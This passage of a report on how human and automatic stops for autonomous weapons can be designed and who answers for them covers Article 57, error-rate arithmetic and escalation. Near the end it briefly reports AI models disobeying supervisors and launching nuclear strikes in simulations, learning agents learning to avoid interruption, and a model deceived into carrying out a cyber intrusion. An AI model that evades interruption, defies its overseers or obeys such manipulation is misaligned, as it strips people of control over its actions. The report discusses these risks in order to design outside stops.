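Other parts of Article 57 address "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but paragraph 2(b) doesn't specify who must cancel or suspend an attack. Quéguiner, a legal adviser at the ICRC, concludes that the duty applies at every level and binds each member of the armed forces personally. For example, a tank driver who has orders to destroy a bridge and sees fleeing civilians sheltering under it must at least hold fire while they leave, or ask superiors to confirm the order.

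Some governments wanted a narrower duty. Switzerland at first accepted these obligations only for commanders of battalions or larger units, but withdrew that reservation in 2005. Britain said the duty binds only people with "the authority and the practical possibility" to cancel or suspend. During the negotiations, Brazil said it understood "apparent" to mean "becoming aware" or "realizing".

Brazil's understanding seems to require that a person realise the mistake, which does not happen if the munition's software identifies the vehicle as probably a tractor but no person sees the result. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) takes a broader view, under which an autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack based on evidence it receives from outside or develops itself. The broader view is more convincing, because otherwise an army could escape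 the duty by keeping its own people uninformed.

"Apparent" is still a demanding standard. An alarm with a 9% chance of being right, like those in the earlier flight example, does not make it apparent that the target is a tractor, but it raises a doubt. Article 57 separately requires planners to do everything feasible to verify a target. In Quéguiner's reading, they must get more information before attacking if in doubt.

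### States outside the treaty

According to a paper published by Chatham House, the United States signed the protocol on 12 December 1977, the day it opened for signature, but never ratified it. India, Israel, Pakistan and Türkiye are not parties either. Customary law still binds these states. Rule 19 of the ICRC's list of customary rules, which Henckaerts sets out in *Study on customary international humanitarian law*, requires each side to do "everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack" in the same circumstances as paragraph 2(b). The rule applies in civil wars as well as wars between states.

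The customary duty is limited to what is feasible, a word that paragraph 2(b) does not use, so it is more forgiving to a commander who cannot reach a weapon. States can dispute the ICRC's account of custom, but the United States appears to accept the substance of this rule. A US Air Force pamphlet used the wording of paragraph 2(b) in 1976, before governments had adopted the treaty. The Air Force withdrew the pamphlet in 1995, but later American military guidance also includes the duty. The American proposal at Geneva for feasible measures to call off an attack also suggests that the United States accepts the rule.

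### Does an automatic stop fulfil the duty?

The ICRC argues in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that an automatic stop is not enough by itself. Instructions issued before an attack cannot be sufficient precautions, it reasons, because the duty to cancel or suspend the attack continues while it is under way. The ICRC considers an attack with an autonomous weapon to begin when a person activates the weapon. On that view, the duty would last for the munition's whole forty-minute flight.

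The ICRC therefore wants users to be able to supervise such weapons, intervene and deactivate them in time, "to the maximum extent feasible". Where this is not feasible, it says the weapon must have an effective mechanism to destroy or neutralize itself. The paper also calls for a backup that deactivates the weapon once it no longer serves its military purpose. The ICRC thus treats the automatic stop as a fallback, whereas the December 2025 rolling text at Geneva used "and/or", which let states choose it freely.

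Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, rejects the premise that people must make these assessments. Jensen argues that Article 57 requires a particular analysis, which a machine may one day carry out as well as a person or better, and that the law should demand the "best application possible", whether a person or a machine achieves it. Jensen draws on *Keynote Address to Israel Defense Forces' Third International Conference* (Ney, 2019), in which the Pentagon's general counsel said that human control "is not, and should not be, an end in itself".

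Jensen's and the ICRC's positions are closer in practice than in theory. Jensen accepts that no state may field an autonomous weapon that cannot apply the required precautions, and the ICRC accepts that some weapons will operate without live intervention. In the munition's case, the published tests of runtime monitors offer little support for relying on a machine alone. Jensen's argument is stronger for simple conditions that a machine can check reliably, such as whether a dive will end outside the permitted area.

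### When the commander has no live link

A working link lets people divert a weapon or call off an attack already under way, as two incidents from NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia show. Quéguiner recounts that a pilot who had already launched a weapon at a radar noticed a church nearby and steered the weapon into woods, where it exploded harmlessly. On 14 April, after several strikes on a convoy, planners began to doubt that it was military, because Yugoslav forces rarely travelled in such large groups. They suspended the attack for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look, then cancelled the operation when they learned that there were civilian vehicles among the military ones.

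The planners reacted to the convoy's odd size, which a monitor would have flagged only if someone had thought to include size among its checks. They also stopped late, after aircraft had already hit the convoy. Quéguiner comments that the planners were right to act on their doubts but might still be liable for not having them sooner.

A commander who cannot contact a weapon does not automatically break the law. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, and some cruise missiles fly for about 100 minutes and may or may not allow an abort. Jensen quotes the observation that people have used weapons without seeing the target area in real time since at least the invention of the catapult.

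The munition differs from a shell, however, because a gun crew chooses the target before firing, whereas the munition may select a vehicle half an hour after launch. The ICRC argues that the munition's user must therefore assess in advance every strike it might make, across the whole area and period of its operation, including foreseeable changes. Using an autonomous weapon also does not excuse a failure to take precautions that another weapon would have allowed. If the platoon had a munition with a more jam-resistant link that could do the same job, the commander might have to use it.

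When a commander has lost contact, responsibility therefore depends heavily on decisions made at launch, and on whether the unit expected jamming or farmers were likely to be working in the area. An automatic stop can make the advance assessment easier, because if the munition holds fire whenever the link fails, the commander does not have to predict what it might attack unsupervised. The ICRC would go further and allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, which would exclude the farmland in this example.

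### The argument for human-only stops

Some people hold that only a person should be able to stop a weapon. Their case can be set out as follows:

1. Stopping a weapon can cost lives.
2. A decision that can cost lives needs human judgement at the time.
3. Therefore, stopping a weapon needs human judgement at the time.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Stopping the frigate's gun can lead to deaths. Stopping the munition over empty farmland usually means losing only the drone, although any lost strike might lead to a death later. But if such a remote possibility counted, the argument would also require a person to approve every automatic adjustment to an engine. The argument works only for stops that carry a serious and fairly immediate risk to life.

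The claim that such decisions need human judgement when they are made has some moral appeal. ICRC (2026) objects to "effectively delegating life-and-death decisions to machines". *Comments for the DIB Consultation on AI Policy Principles*, submitted to the Defense Innovation Board by the philosopher Lazar, offers a possible reason. People want those who make decisions affecting their lives to pay attention to them as individuals, which is harder for someone further removed from the outcome. An engineer choosing a confidence threshold cannot consider the particular person it will affect. Lazar calls this argument "somewhat more speculative" than his concern about responsibility.

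Rules set in advance are the main difficulty for the claim that every life-and-death decision needs human judgement at the time. When a frigate's captain switches its gun to automatic, the captain accepts that the gun will fire without a further order. The claim would rule this out too, so a navy could not consistently use it to forbid automatic stops while allowing automatic fire.

The ICRC's legal position does not support the claim either. The ICRC requires human judgement about each attack, but recognises that with an autonomous weapon this judgement comes before activation. It also accepts self-destruction and self-neutralization when live intervention is not feasible, even though these mechanisms act without anyone's judgement at the time.

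Rules set in advance can become unsuitable when circumstances change. The ICRC would limit autonomous weapons to targets whose legal status is likely to remain stable between activation and the strike. A similar test could apply to rules for stopping. A rule to hold fire when the barrel points into the helicopters' lane remains sensible for as long as the helicopters use that lane, but a rule to continue the dive if confidence is above 70% can become a bad one within minutes if farmers return to their fields.

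The claim therefore holds in a weaker form. When circumstances can change in ways that the rule does not cover, people must exercise judgement as events unfold. This is a good reason to let a person order a stop wherever possible, but it does not justify forbidding an automatic stop whose condition is stable and easy to measure.

### The argument that anyone may stop an attack

The opposing argument is that ending force needs less authority than starting it, because killing is irreversible, while a delayed attack can often resume. Article 57 has a similar imbalance. Commanders usually plan and decide on attacks, but a tank driver who sees that an attack has become unlawful must suspend it without waiting for permission. If a low-ranking soldier can stop an attack, perhaps a runtime monitor should be able to too.

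The tank example does not establish that an automated monitor should make the final decision. The driver can explain what happened under the bridge, ask for confirmation and answer for the decision, but a monitor can do none of this. This difference matters less if the monitor only suspends the attack and a person decides whether to resume it.

Even on land, a stop can undermine a military plan. Quéguiner considers a plan to destroy every bridge across a river to block an advancing army. Leaving one bridge standing could defeat the purpose, so some lawyers argue that individual drivers should assume their commanders have weighed the civilian harm correctly. Quéguiner replies that this cannot excuse a driver who ignores new facts.

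The ship's gun is a harder case because holding fire removes a defence from two hundred people while a missile attack continues. The missile carries no crew, so stopping protects nobody unless the gun has misidentified its target. The frigate's crew may also have only a few seconds to check, whereas NATO's planners could spend 20 minutes checking a convoy.

Stopping the use of force requires less authority than starting it, but only when stopping is the less dangerous choice. When stopping is more dangerous, as on a ship under attack, the power to stop needs safeguards at least as strong as those on the power to fire. A captain could still authorise an automatic stop in advance, especially one with a reliable trigger such as the angle of the gun barrel. That decision would rest on the captain's judgement of how dangerous stopping would be.

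### Who answers for what?

People are responsible for a stop, whether a person or a machine triggers it. The draft text at Geneva stated that responsibility cannot pass to machines, which Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed. Several people can be responsible at once. Writing about how armies verify targets, Quéguiner finds a level of liability for each link in the chain. Intelligence services are responsible for unreliable information, and planners are responsible if they have reliable information but make bad decisions through incompetence, negligence or bad faith.

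The same approach works for stops. The table gives examples of conduct that could make each person responsible.

| Person | The munition hits the farmer after a missed stop | A missile hits the frigate after a false stop |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who set the threshold | Ignored tests in which the software confused tractors with tanks | Chose a setting that ordinary radar interference would trigger |
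| Official who approved the system | Accepted tests that included no farm vehicles | Accepted tests that included no decoys or jamming |
| Commander who deployed it | Launched it over fields that people were known to be working in | Kept the setting for a quiet watch when an attack was likely |
| Operator who overrode a stop | Resumed the dive without checking the video | Not applicable, since an override would have restored the gun |
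| Operator who failed to act | Recognised the tractor in time and did nothing | Knew the stop was a mistake, had restart authority and did not use it |

It is particularly hard to judge afterwards whether an operator was right to override a stop. In the earlier example, only 9% of the monitor's alarms were correct, so an operator who overrode all of them would be right about ten times in eleven. But if someone died after an override, the ignored warning would look damning. The override might still have been wrong, because stopping can be the better choice even when most alarms are false. Operators can weigh this only if someone has explained the monitor's error rate and how the harm from a needless stop compares with the harm from failing to stop. If nobody has, the people who wrote the training and procedures share responsibility.

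Quéguiner argues that soldiers remain responsible for unlawful acts even when they were following orders. By the same logic, an operator who recognises a tractor on the video and has time to call off the dive remains responsible even if the monitor gave no warning.

### The responsibility gap

Sometimes a weapon kills the wrong person even though nobody involved did anything clearly blameworthy. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias applied to learning machines in 2004. The gap arises because people normally deserve blame only for outcomes they could foresee and influence, and a learning system may behave in ways that nobody involved could predict.

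Lazar describes two ways AI weakens responsibility. Responsibility becomes diffused because many people contribute to the decision, including those who wrote the software, assembled the training data and activated the system. It also becomes diluted because none of them can fully predict what the system will do. When a soldier carries out a collective decision, the soldier can at least answer for the final act. If software replaces the soldier, the last human decision may have been made hours earlier.

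Suppose the engineer chose the munition's threshold after careful tests, and an official approved a monitor that misses 1% of faults. The commander checked that the fields were empty. The operator sent a stop command as soon as the tractor appeared, but jamming blocked the command. The farmer died, but each of the four people has a reasonable defence.

Jensen denies there is an accountability gap. The phrase "those who plan or decide" covers commanders at every level, and Jensen extends responsibility to people involved in research, production, review and approval. Jensen cites Merel Ekelhof's example of a fighter pilot who bombs a target in poor visibility. The pilot relies on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the weapon's guidance, so responsibility is already spread across many people in conventional warfare.

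This is a good answer to the claim that there would be nobody to investigate, but it does not fully answer Lazar. Many people can each have some responsibility without any of them having enough to deserve serious blame. That can also happen when an ordinary shell has a hidden defect. AI makes the problem more common if its behaviour is harder to predict.

Criminal law is poorly suited to such cases because most crimes require intent. The legal scholar Laura Dickinson, whom Jensen cites, recommends administrative accountability through inquiries, disciplinary sanctions and reforms within the armed forces. An inquiry could lead to changes in the threshold or the training even if it could not prove a crime. It would also provide some of the deterrence and guidance that Lazar fears losing, though perhaps not the sense that the right person has been blamed.

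### The moral crumple zone

Sri Lanka argued at Geneva that requiring a human stop would close the responsibility gap, but naming a responsible person is unfair if that person had no real chance to prevent the harm.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this problem a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's metaphor, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

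The sailor at the frigate's console could easily end up in this position. The gun in the earlier example fires before the sailor can react, so the hold-fire switch cannot prevent the first burst. An investigator might still write that the operator "failed to intervene", because the switch was working and the sailor was at the console. The navy would then have someone to blame, but the next sailor would face the same impossible task.

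Before blaming an operator for a missed stop, an inquiry should establish that:

- the operator had information showing that something was wrong
- there was enough time to understand it and act
- the operator had the authority to order a stop
- the command could reach the weapon and take effect

These conditions do not excuse every operator. The watch captain on the Gettysburg delayed for almost five minutes, far longer than a person needs to react, so the case does not fit Elish's description well. However, the Navy also blamed organisational failures.

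### What the logs would have to show

An inquiry can apply these tests only if the system keeps suitable records. Consider a simplified log of the munition's dive, with illustrative figures.

| Seconds into the dive | Recorded by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Munition | Dive begins; target labelled as a tank with 82% confidence |
| 4 | Munition | Confidence falls to 71%; automatic stop set at 70% |
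| 9 | Operator's terminal | Operator sends a stop command |
| 9 to 20 | Munition | No command received; radio interference detected |
| 20 | Munition | Impact |

The operator acted in time, since a stop could have worked until 18.8 seconds into the dive. Investigators should therefore ask why the threshold was 70% and whether the commander expected jamming. The log has to cover both ends of the link, because the munition's records alone would show only that no stop command arrived, and investigators might wrongly conclude that the operator did nothing.

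The log should also record what the operator's screen displayed, because the operator cannot be held responsible for information the software never showed. Investigators would need the software version, the settings in force, and the names of the people who chose and approved them. For an override, the log should show the warning, the person who dismissed it and any reason they gave. Records from uneventful flights would help show whether the monitor that operators ignored was reliable or usually wrong.

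Timing matters most for the gun. If the clocks in the console and the gun differ by two seconds, investigators may not be able to tell whether the sailor ordered a hold before or after a burst that began four seconds into the incident.

A munition's records may be destroyed on impact, and jamming may prevent it from transmitting them. The unit that launches it can keep a copy of the launch settings and of everything the terminal sent and received. That would preserve evidence about the people involved, but not about what the camera recorded after the link failed.

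Even a complete log might not explain the software's choice. Lazar notes that people can check a machine-learning system's results but can't always tell why it produced them. In August 2026 the ICRC urged governments to keep the draft Geneva text's paragraph requiring autonomous weapons to be traceable and explainable. According to Human Rights Watch, the final version dropped the references to both.

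## How can human and automatic stops be combined?

A weapon can have both a human stop and an automatic one, but its designers must decide what happens when the operator's decision conflicts with the runtime monitor's output, or when the operator does not respond. The table describes four arrangements.

| Arrangement | How it works | If the operator does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Either can stop | The operator or the monitor can stop the weapon alone. | The monitor can still stop it. |
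| Both must agree | The weapon stops only if the operator and the monitor both call for it. | The weapon continues. |
| Pause and confirm | The monitor suspends the attack. The operator then confirms the stop or lets the attack resume. | The attack stays suspended. |
| Stop unless overridden | The monitor begins a full stop, which goes ahead unless the operator cancels it in time. | The stop goes ahead. |

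Auto GCAS follows the "stop unless overridden" pattern, because a conscious pilot can interrupt a recovery. Directive 3000.09 allows "pause and confirm" for a weapon that cannot stay within its commander's limits.

### How often each arrangement goes wrong

Suppose the operator misses 30% of faults and wrongly stops 2% of sound missions, while the monitor misses 1% and wrongly stops 1%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one does not change the chance of a mistake by the other.

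If either the human or the automatic system can stop the weapon alone, a fault gets through only when both miss it, which happens in 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.3% of cases. A sound mission continues only if neither stops it, so the false-stop rate is 1 − (0.98 × 0.99), or about 3%. If both must agree to stop the weapon, about 31% of faults get through (1 − 0.70 × 0.99), but only 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.02% of sound missions are wrongly stopped.

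| Arrangement | Missed stops | False stops | Missed and false stops if nobody can reach the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either can stop | 0.3% | 3% | 1% and 1% |
| Both must agree | 31% | 0.02% | 100% and 0% |
| Pause and confirm | 31% | 0.02%, plus a delay on about 1% of sound missions | 1% and 1% |
| Stop unless overridden | 31% | 0.02% | 1% and 1% |

The last three arrangements have the same error rates when the operator answers every alarm, because in each a stop needs both an alarm and an operator who does not dismiss it. "Pause and confirm" has the advantage that the weapon does no harm while the operator decides. The pause may also improve the operator's judgement. If an operator prompted to look closely misses only 10% of faults, the arrangement misses about 11% instead of 31%.

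Refineries and chemical plants make a similar choice when they connect two sensors to an emergency shutdown. In an example from Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018), a single sensor fails to act in 3.3% of emergencies. If either of two sensors can trigger the shutdown, the failure rate falls to 0.14%, but the rate of needless shutdowns doubles. If both must detect a hazard, needless shutdowns almost disappear, but the failure rate rises to 6.6%, so Kenexis considers this arrangement suitable only where safety requirements are low.

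Those two sensors are equally good, but our operator misses 30 times as many faults as the monitor. In the earlier example of 100,000 flights, the monitor alone missed one fault and caused 999 false stops. On these figures, letting the operator stop the weapon too is hardly worthwhile, because it catches 0.7 more faults on average and adds about 1,980 false stops, or some 2,800 for each extra fault caught.

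However, the monitor may be much worse at detecting some kinds of fault than others. Suppose it cannot detect one fault in five, such as when the software confidently labels a tractor as a tank. The monitor then misses about 21 of the 100 faults. The operator catches nearly 15 of these, with about 136 false stops for each one caught, which may be acceptable over farmland. The human stop is therefore mainly useful for catching faults that the monitor cannot detect.

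### Errors that people and monitors share

An operator adds little protection if the conditions that mislead the monitor also mislead the operator. Smoke that hides a tractor from the munition's camera also hides it from anyone watching the video. The table shows the effect if half or all of the monitor's errors have causes that also mislead the operator, while their separate error rates stay the same.

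| | Independent errors | Half shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either can stop: missed stops | 0.3% | 0.65% | 1% |
| Either can stop: false stops | 3% | 2.5% | 2% |
| Both must agree: missed stops | 31% | 30% | 30% |
| Both must agree: false stops | 0.02% | 0.5% | 1% |

Shared errors mainly weaken the benefit that led designers to choose the arrangement. When all the monitor's errors are shared, "either can stop" misses more than three times as many faults, and "both must agree" causes 50 times as many false stops. The industrial safety firm exida describes the same pattern for pairs of sensors that can fail from a common cause.

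A second AI monitor may share more of the first one's errors than a person would. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared how well people and four AI models detected synthetic images. On a scale where 1 means two judges were right and wrong on exactly the same images, pairs of models scored 0.66 to 0.84, while people and any one model scored 0.26 to 0.34. If two monitors each missed 1% of faults and their errors were as closely related as those models', both would miss the same fault in about 0.7% to 0.8% of cases. If their errors were independent, this would happen in 0.01% of cases.

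People may also overlook how much their evidence overlaps with the machine's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models someone who wrongly treats the AI's judgement as independent and so counts the shared evidence twice. For example, an operator who sees a tank in a blurred video may become nearly certain after reading the AI's label "tank", even though the label is based on the same video.

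One remedy is to have people judge before they see the machine's answer. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied an arrangement in which a person and an AI decide separately and a second person settles any disagreement. Across six datasets, on subjects including skin cancer and geopolitical forecasts, this arrangement was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. The advantage shrinks when people and machines tend to make the same choices.

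With our error rates and two operators who err independently, this arrangement would miss about 9% of faults and wrongly stop 0.08% of sound missions. The second operator would have to decide in only about 3% of missions. The arrangement could work well for reviewing a list of proposed targets, but a munition in a 20-second dive leaves little time to consult anyone else.

### When a person should override the machine

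An override can correct a false alarm or put a faulty weapon back into action. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) examined seven medical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's opinion and then gave a final answer. Doctors who kept their own diagnosis when the AI disagreed were right only 43% of the time in the four studies where the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and 71% of the time in the three where the doctors were slightly more accurate to begin with.

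Campagner and colleagues call the first pattern a "dominance trap", in which the machine is better overall but people fail to identify the cases it gets wrong. Our operator is also much worse than the monitor at catching faults. But faults on real missions are much rarer than illnesses in a set of test cases, so this is not necessarily a good reason to forbid overrides.

If 1 mission in 1,000 has a fault, only 9% of the monitor's alarms are right. When the operator checks an alarm and judges the mission sound, the chance of a fault falls to 2.9%. For the munition over farmland, stopping was worthwhile only if the chance of a fault was above 4.8%, so the operator should be allowed to continue. For the frigate's gun on a quiet watch, the threshold was 1%, so the gun should stay stopped even if the sailor thinks nothing is wrong.

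The operator's skill matters too. Over farmland, overriding a stop is no longer worthwhile if the operator wrongly dismisses more than about half of the real alarms. A navy or army could measure this error rate in exercises before deciding who may override a stop.

### Restart authority

Once a weapon has reached a safe state, restarting it is usually less urgent than overriding an alarm, so there is time to get better evidence. If a second person independently checks the frigate's gun and also finds nothing wrong, the chance of a fault falls from 2.9% to 0.9%, which is just low enough to restart the gun on a quiet watch. The second person has to examine the gun's data, because someone who only approves the first person's conclusion adds no new evidence.

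During a missile attack, waiting for a second check could be fatal, and stopping the gun is worthwhile only if the alarm is at least 91% likely to be right. The sailor at the console should therefore be able to restore the gun immediately after an ordinary alarm, but should not be able to override the limit on where the gun may point. When the barrel leaves the helicopters' lane, the safety computer can restore the firing circuit automatically, because the angle sensors that triggered the stop can also confirm that the danger has passed.

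Automatic restart is riskier when the cause of the stop is unclear. If a munition's monitor stops flagging strange images, smoke may have cleared from the camera's view, or the monitor may have failed. A person should check before the munition attacks again. If the same alarm keeps returning, the munition should end its mission.

### Five systems compared

The table shows the arrangement that seems to suit each system best, given the errors it can make and the time available.

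| System | Arrangement | Who may restart it |
|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition | Either can stop; the munition also pauses before each dive for approval | An operator who has seen the live video |
| Ship's gun, quiet watch | Either can stop | Two people who have checked it separately |
| Ship's gun, missile attack | The sailor can stop it; only simple physical limits stop it automatically | The sailor, at once |
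| Uncrewed aircraft beside a crewed one | Either can stop | The flight computer for collision avoidance; a person for weapons |
| Targeting software | Pause and confirm for each doubtful target; either can stop the whole system | A second reviewer for a target; a commander for the system |
| Network-defence agent | Either can stop, using controls outside the agent | A security officer whose account the agent cannot use |

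The main considerations for the loitering munition are the harm from a missed stop and the unreliable radio link. Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, recommends that a system pause for a limited time before a high-stakes action and abort if authorisation does not arrive. A munition attacking near protected civilian infrastructure would need a person's explicit approval. However, an enemy could then protect its tanks by jamming the approval signal. ICRC (2023) reports that most manufacturers of existing loitering munitions say that a human operator controls the release of force, but some also suggest that their munitions could attack without one.

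For the ship's gun, the most important factors are time and the danger of a false stop. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring a person to approve every interception in a mass drone attack can lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire by itself. Even requiring both the sailor and the monitor to agree would stop the gun too readily during an attack, because the stops they both support would be right about 78% of the time in our example, below the 91% threshold. Stronger evidence, such as a friendly pilot calling on the radio, can justify an immediate human stop.

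An uncrewed aircraft that accompanies a crewed fighter could collide with it before the pilot, who is also busy flying, could respond. An automatic stop for collision avoidance is therefore essential. The uncrewed aircraft also has a better safe state than a munition because it can turn away and fly home. Daily Sabah reports that the American YFQ-44A handles its own navigation and return to base, while a human operator can intervene or abort the mission. This resembles an "either can stop" arrangement, though a routine return to base does not show that the aircraft can detect its own faults.

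Scale is the main problem with targeting software, because one error can affect hundreds of recommendations. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that bringing modern AI into more kinds of military work is a more urgent issue than autonomy itself. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) warns that unexpected behaviour in battle-management software could make weapons' targeting inaccurate.

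Pausing a single recommendation usually does little harm, so "pause and confirm" suits this software. The Belfer Center at Harvard describes warning systems that look for civilians and symbols marking humanitarian sites, and can pause attacks when they find either. If the software made 1,000 sound recommendations a day, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would send ten of them to a reviewer. At 20%, it would send 200, and the reviewer might begin approving them without checking them properly.

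### Why a software agent needs an outside stop

A network-defence agent is an AI program that can investigate an intrusion and respond to it, for example by blocking accounts or disconnecting computers. It works faster than people can follow, and it may have access to the same systems that people would use to stop it. Instructing the agent to stop when something goes wrong is useful, but this works only if the agent detects the problem, interprets the instruction correctly and still functions well enough to follow it.

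An attacker may also persuade the agent that nothing is wrong. Oktenli describes a cyberattack, disclosed in November 2025, in which a state-linked group convinced an AI model that it was in an authorised defensive exercise. The model then carried out most of an intrusion against about thirty organisations. Oktenli concludes that the binding check on an AI's authority should be outside the model, where an attacker cannot influence it through the model's inputs.

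Interrupting a system that keeps learning can also affect what it learns. If stopping an agent always lowers its score in training, it may learn to avoid situations where people stop it. The Defense Innovation Board cited research showing that some learning agents can be trained to behave well despite interruptions, but called this "no easy task".

The outside stop can be fairly simple. The agent needs accounts and permissions to act, so a separate system can cancel them. A commentary on jcmunera.pages.dev recommends being able to revoke an agent's identity instantly on every system it uses, and preventing agents from changing the logs. Ordinary firewalls can keep running after the agent stops, which reduces the opening for an intruder. According to Autokaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*, joint guidance from the "Five Eyes" cyber agencies of the United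 States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand advises organisations to assume that such agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to put reversibility and containing risks ahead of efficiency.

### Two automated forces

Stopping is hardest when opposing forces' automated systems respond to each other, the situation that worried the Defense Innovation Board, because each system may be working as designed. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. The study was exploratory and drew on one game, so it shows how this might happen but not how likely it is.

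An automatic limit can stop rapid escalation sooner than a person can. Suppose each side's system answers every attack half a second later with one 50% larger. A person who takes 11 seconds to order a stop would act after 22 replies. In theory, the last reply would be more than 7,000 times the size of the first attack, though both sides would run out of ammunition long before then. An automatic limit that barred any reply more than five times the size of the first attack would block the fourth reply, two seconds after the first attack.

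The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes safeguards that would restrict AI systems when a conflict passed a preset level of intensity, giving leaders time to assess it. It compares them to stock-market trading halts, but an army can halt only its own weapons, whereas an exchange can halt all its traders at once.

### Can a machine recognise escalation?

A monitor can count missiles, measure their distance from a border or check whether a target is on a forbidden list. But whether an attack is "escalatory", the word the Pentagon dropped from its principle in 2020, also depends on how the opponent interprets it. Destroying a radar may seem limited to the attacker, but if that radar warns of nuclear attacks, the opponent may think a nuclear strike is coming.

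Researchers who simulate crises often avoid this problem by assigning each action a score. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had a small language model play eight countries for 14 simulated days. The model chose each country's actions from a list of 27, scored from −2 (for steps such as opening peace talks) to 60 (for nuclear escalation). A monitor could use a similar table of scores, but it would depend on the table's assumptions about what each action means.

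Their experiment tested ways to prevent escalation, not ways to stop it. Asking the model to consider ways to de-escalate cut its average escalation score by 57%, and reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by up to 48%. The researchers ran each version ten times from a neutral starting point. They did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so the results cannot show whether a more restrained country would have been worse off.

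A monitor can recognise accidents more easily than escalation in general. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The simulation occasionally replaced a leader's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that leader knew it was an accident. Such accidents occurred in 86% of the games. In two cases, they led to all-out nuclear war when the leader had chosen a nuclear campaign or a final nuclear warning. A monitor that compared each order with the action about to follow could have blocked both accidents, but the orders themselves were already severe escalations.

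Preventing an accident is better than explaining it afterwards, because the opponent may not believe the explanation and, as the Small Wars Journal points out, autonomous weapons may leave few records to check it against.

### The risk of stopping alone

If one side pauses, the other may stop too or may take advantage. In Payne's games without a deadline, the model GPT-5.2 usually showed restraint. Its opponents learned that they could safely escalate against it, and it lost all four of its games against them. This is weak evidence about real governments, since the players were AI models and there were only four games, but it illustrates a danger that Elbaum and Panter's scores could not measure.

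Let *q* be the chance that the opponent also holds back, G the harm a pause would then prevent, and L the extra harm if the opponent attacks anyway. Pausing is better when:

*q* > L / (G + L)

If G and L are equal, the opponent must be more than 50% likely to hold back. A partial pause can lower this threshold. If the ships keep their defensive guns running and pause only their attacks, L might fall to a quarter of G, and the threshold to 20%. This is a good reason to have separate stops for offensive and defensive weapons.

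The opponent also has to notice the pause and understand it. Players in a RAND wargame changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve, so switching some systems off could also send a signal. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially signals of de-escalation. An automatic pause may therefore achieve little until a person contacts the other side.

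### Does a human restart limit the damage?

Having a human restart the system gives leaders a chance to find out what happened before the fighting grows. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz's 2026 article, describes the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, whose early-warning system indicated an American nuclear attack in 1983. Petrov correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned, and he told his superiors so instead of reporting an attack. The case shows that human judgement can help, but another officer might have trusted the system.

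The restart rule should not put leaders under a deadline. GPT-5.2 escalated much further in Payne's games with time limits, reaching a median peak of 900 on the escalation scale, compared with 175 in the others. The scenarios differed in other ways too, so the deadline may not explain the whole change, and people may not react as the model did. Still, a pause that ended automatically after ten minutes would give both sides a deadline for striking first. Keeping offensive weapons on hold until a person released them would be safer.

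Requiring a human to restart a paused system limits only one side's part in the fighting, and only for as long as its leaders choose to wait. Horowitz suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, through which countries could share information about military systems that use machine learning. They could use it to explain in advance what an automatic pause looks like and whom to call when one occurs.

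Checking how the other side's AI would behave is much harder. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that no method can yet verify whether an advanced model would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. It also describes simulations in which models disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. An agreement could more realistically cover who may restart a paused weapon and how the two sides would contact each other.
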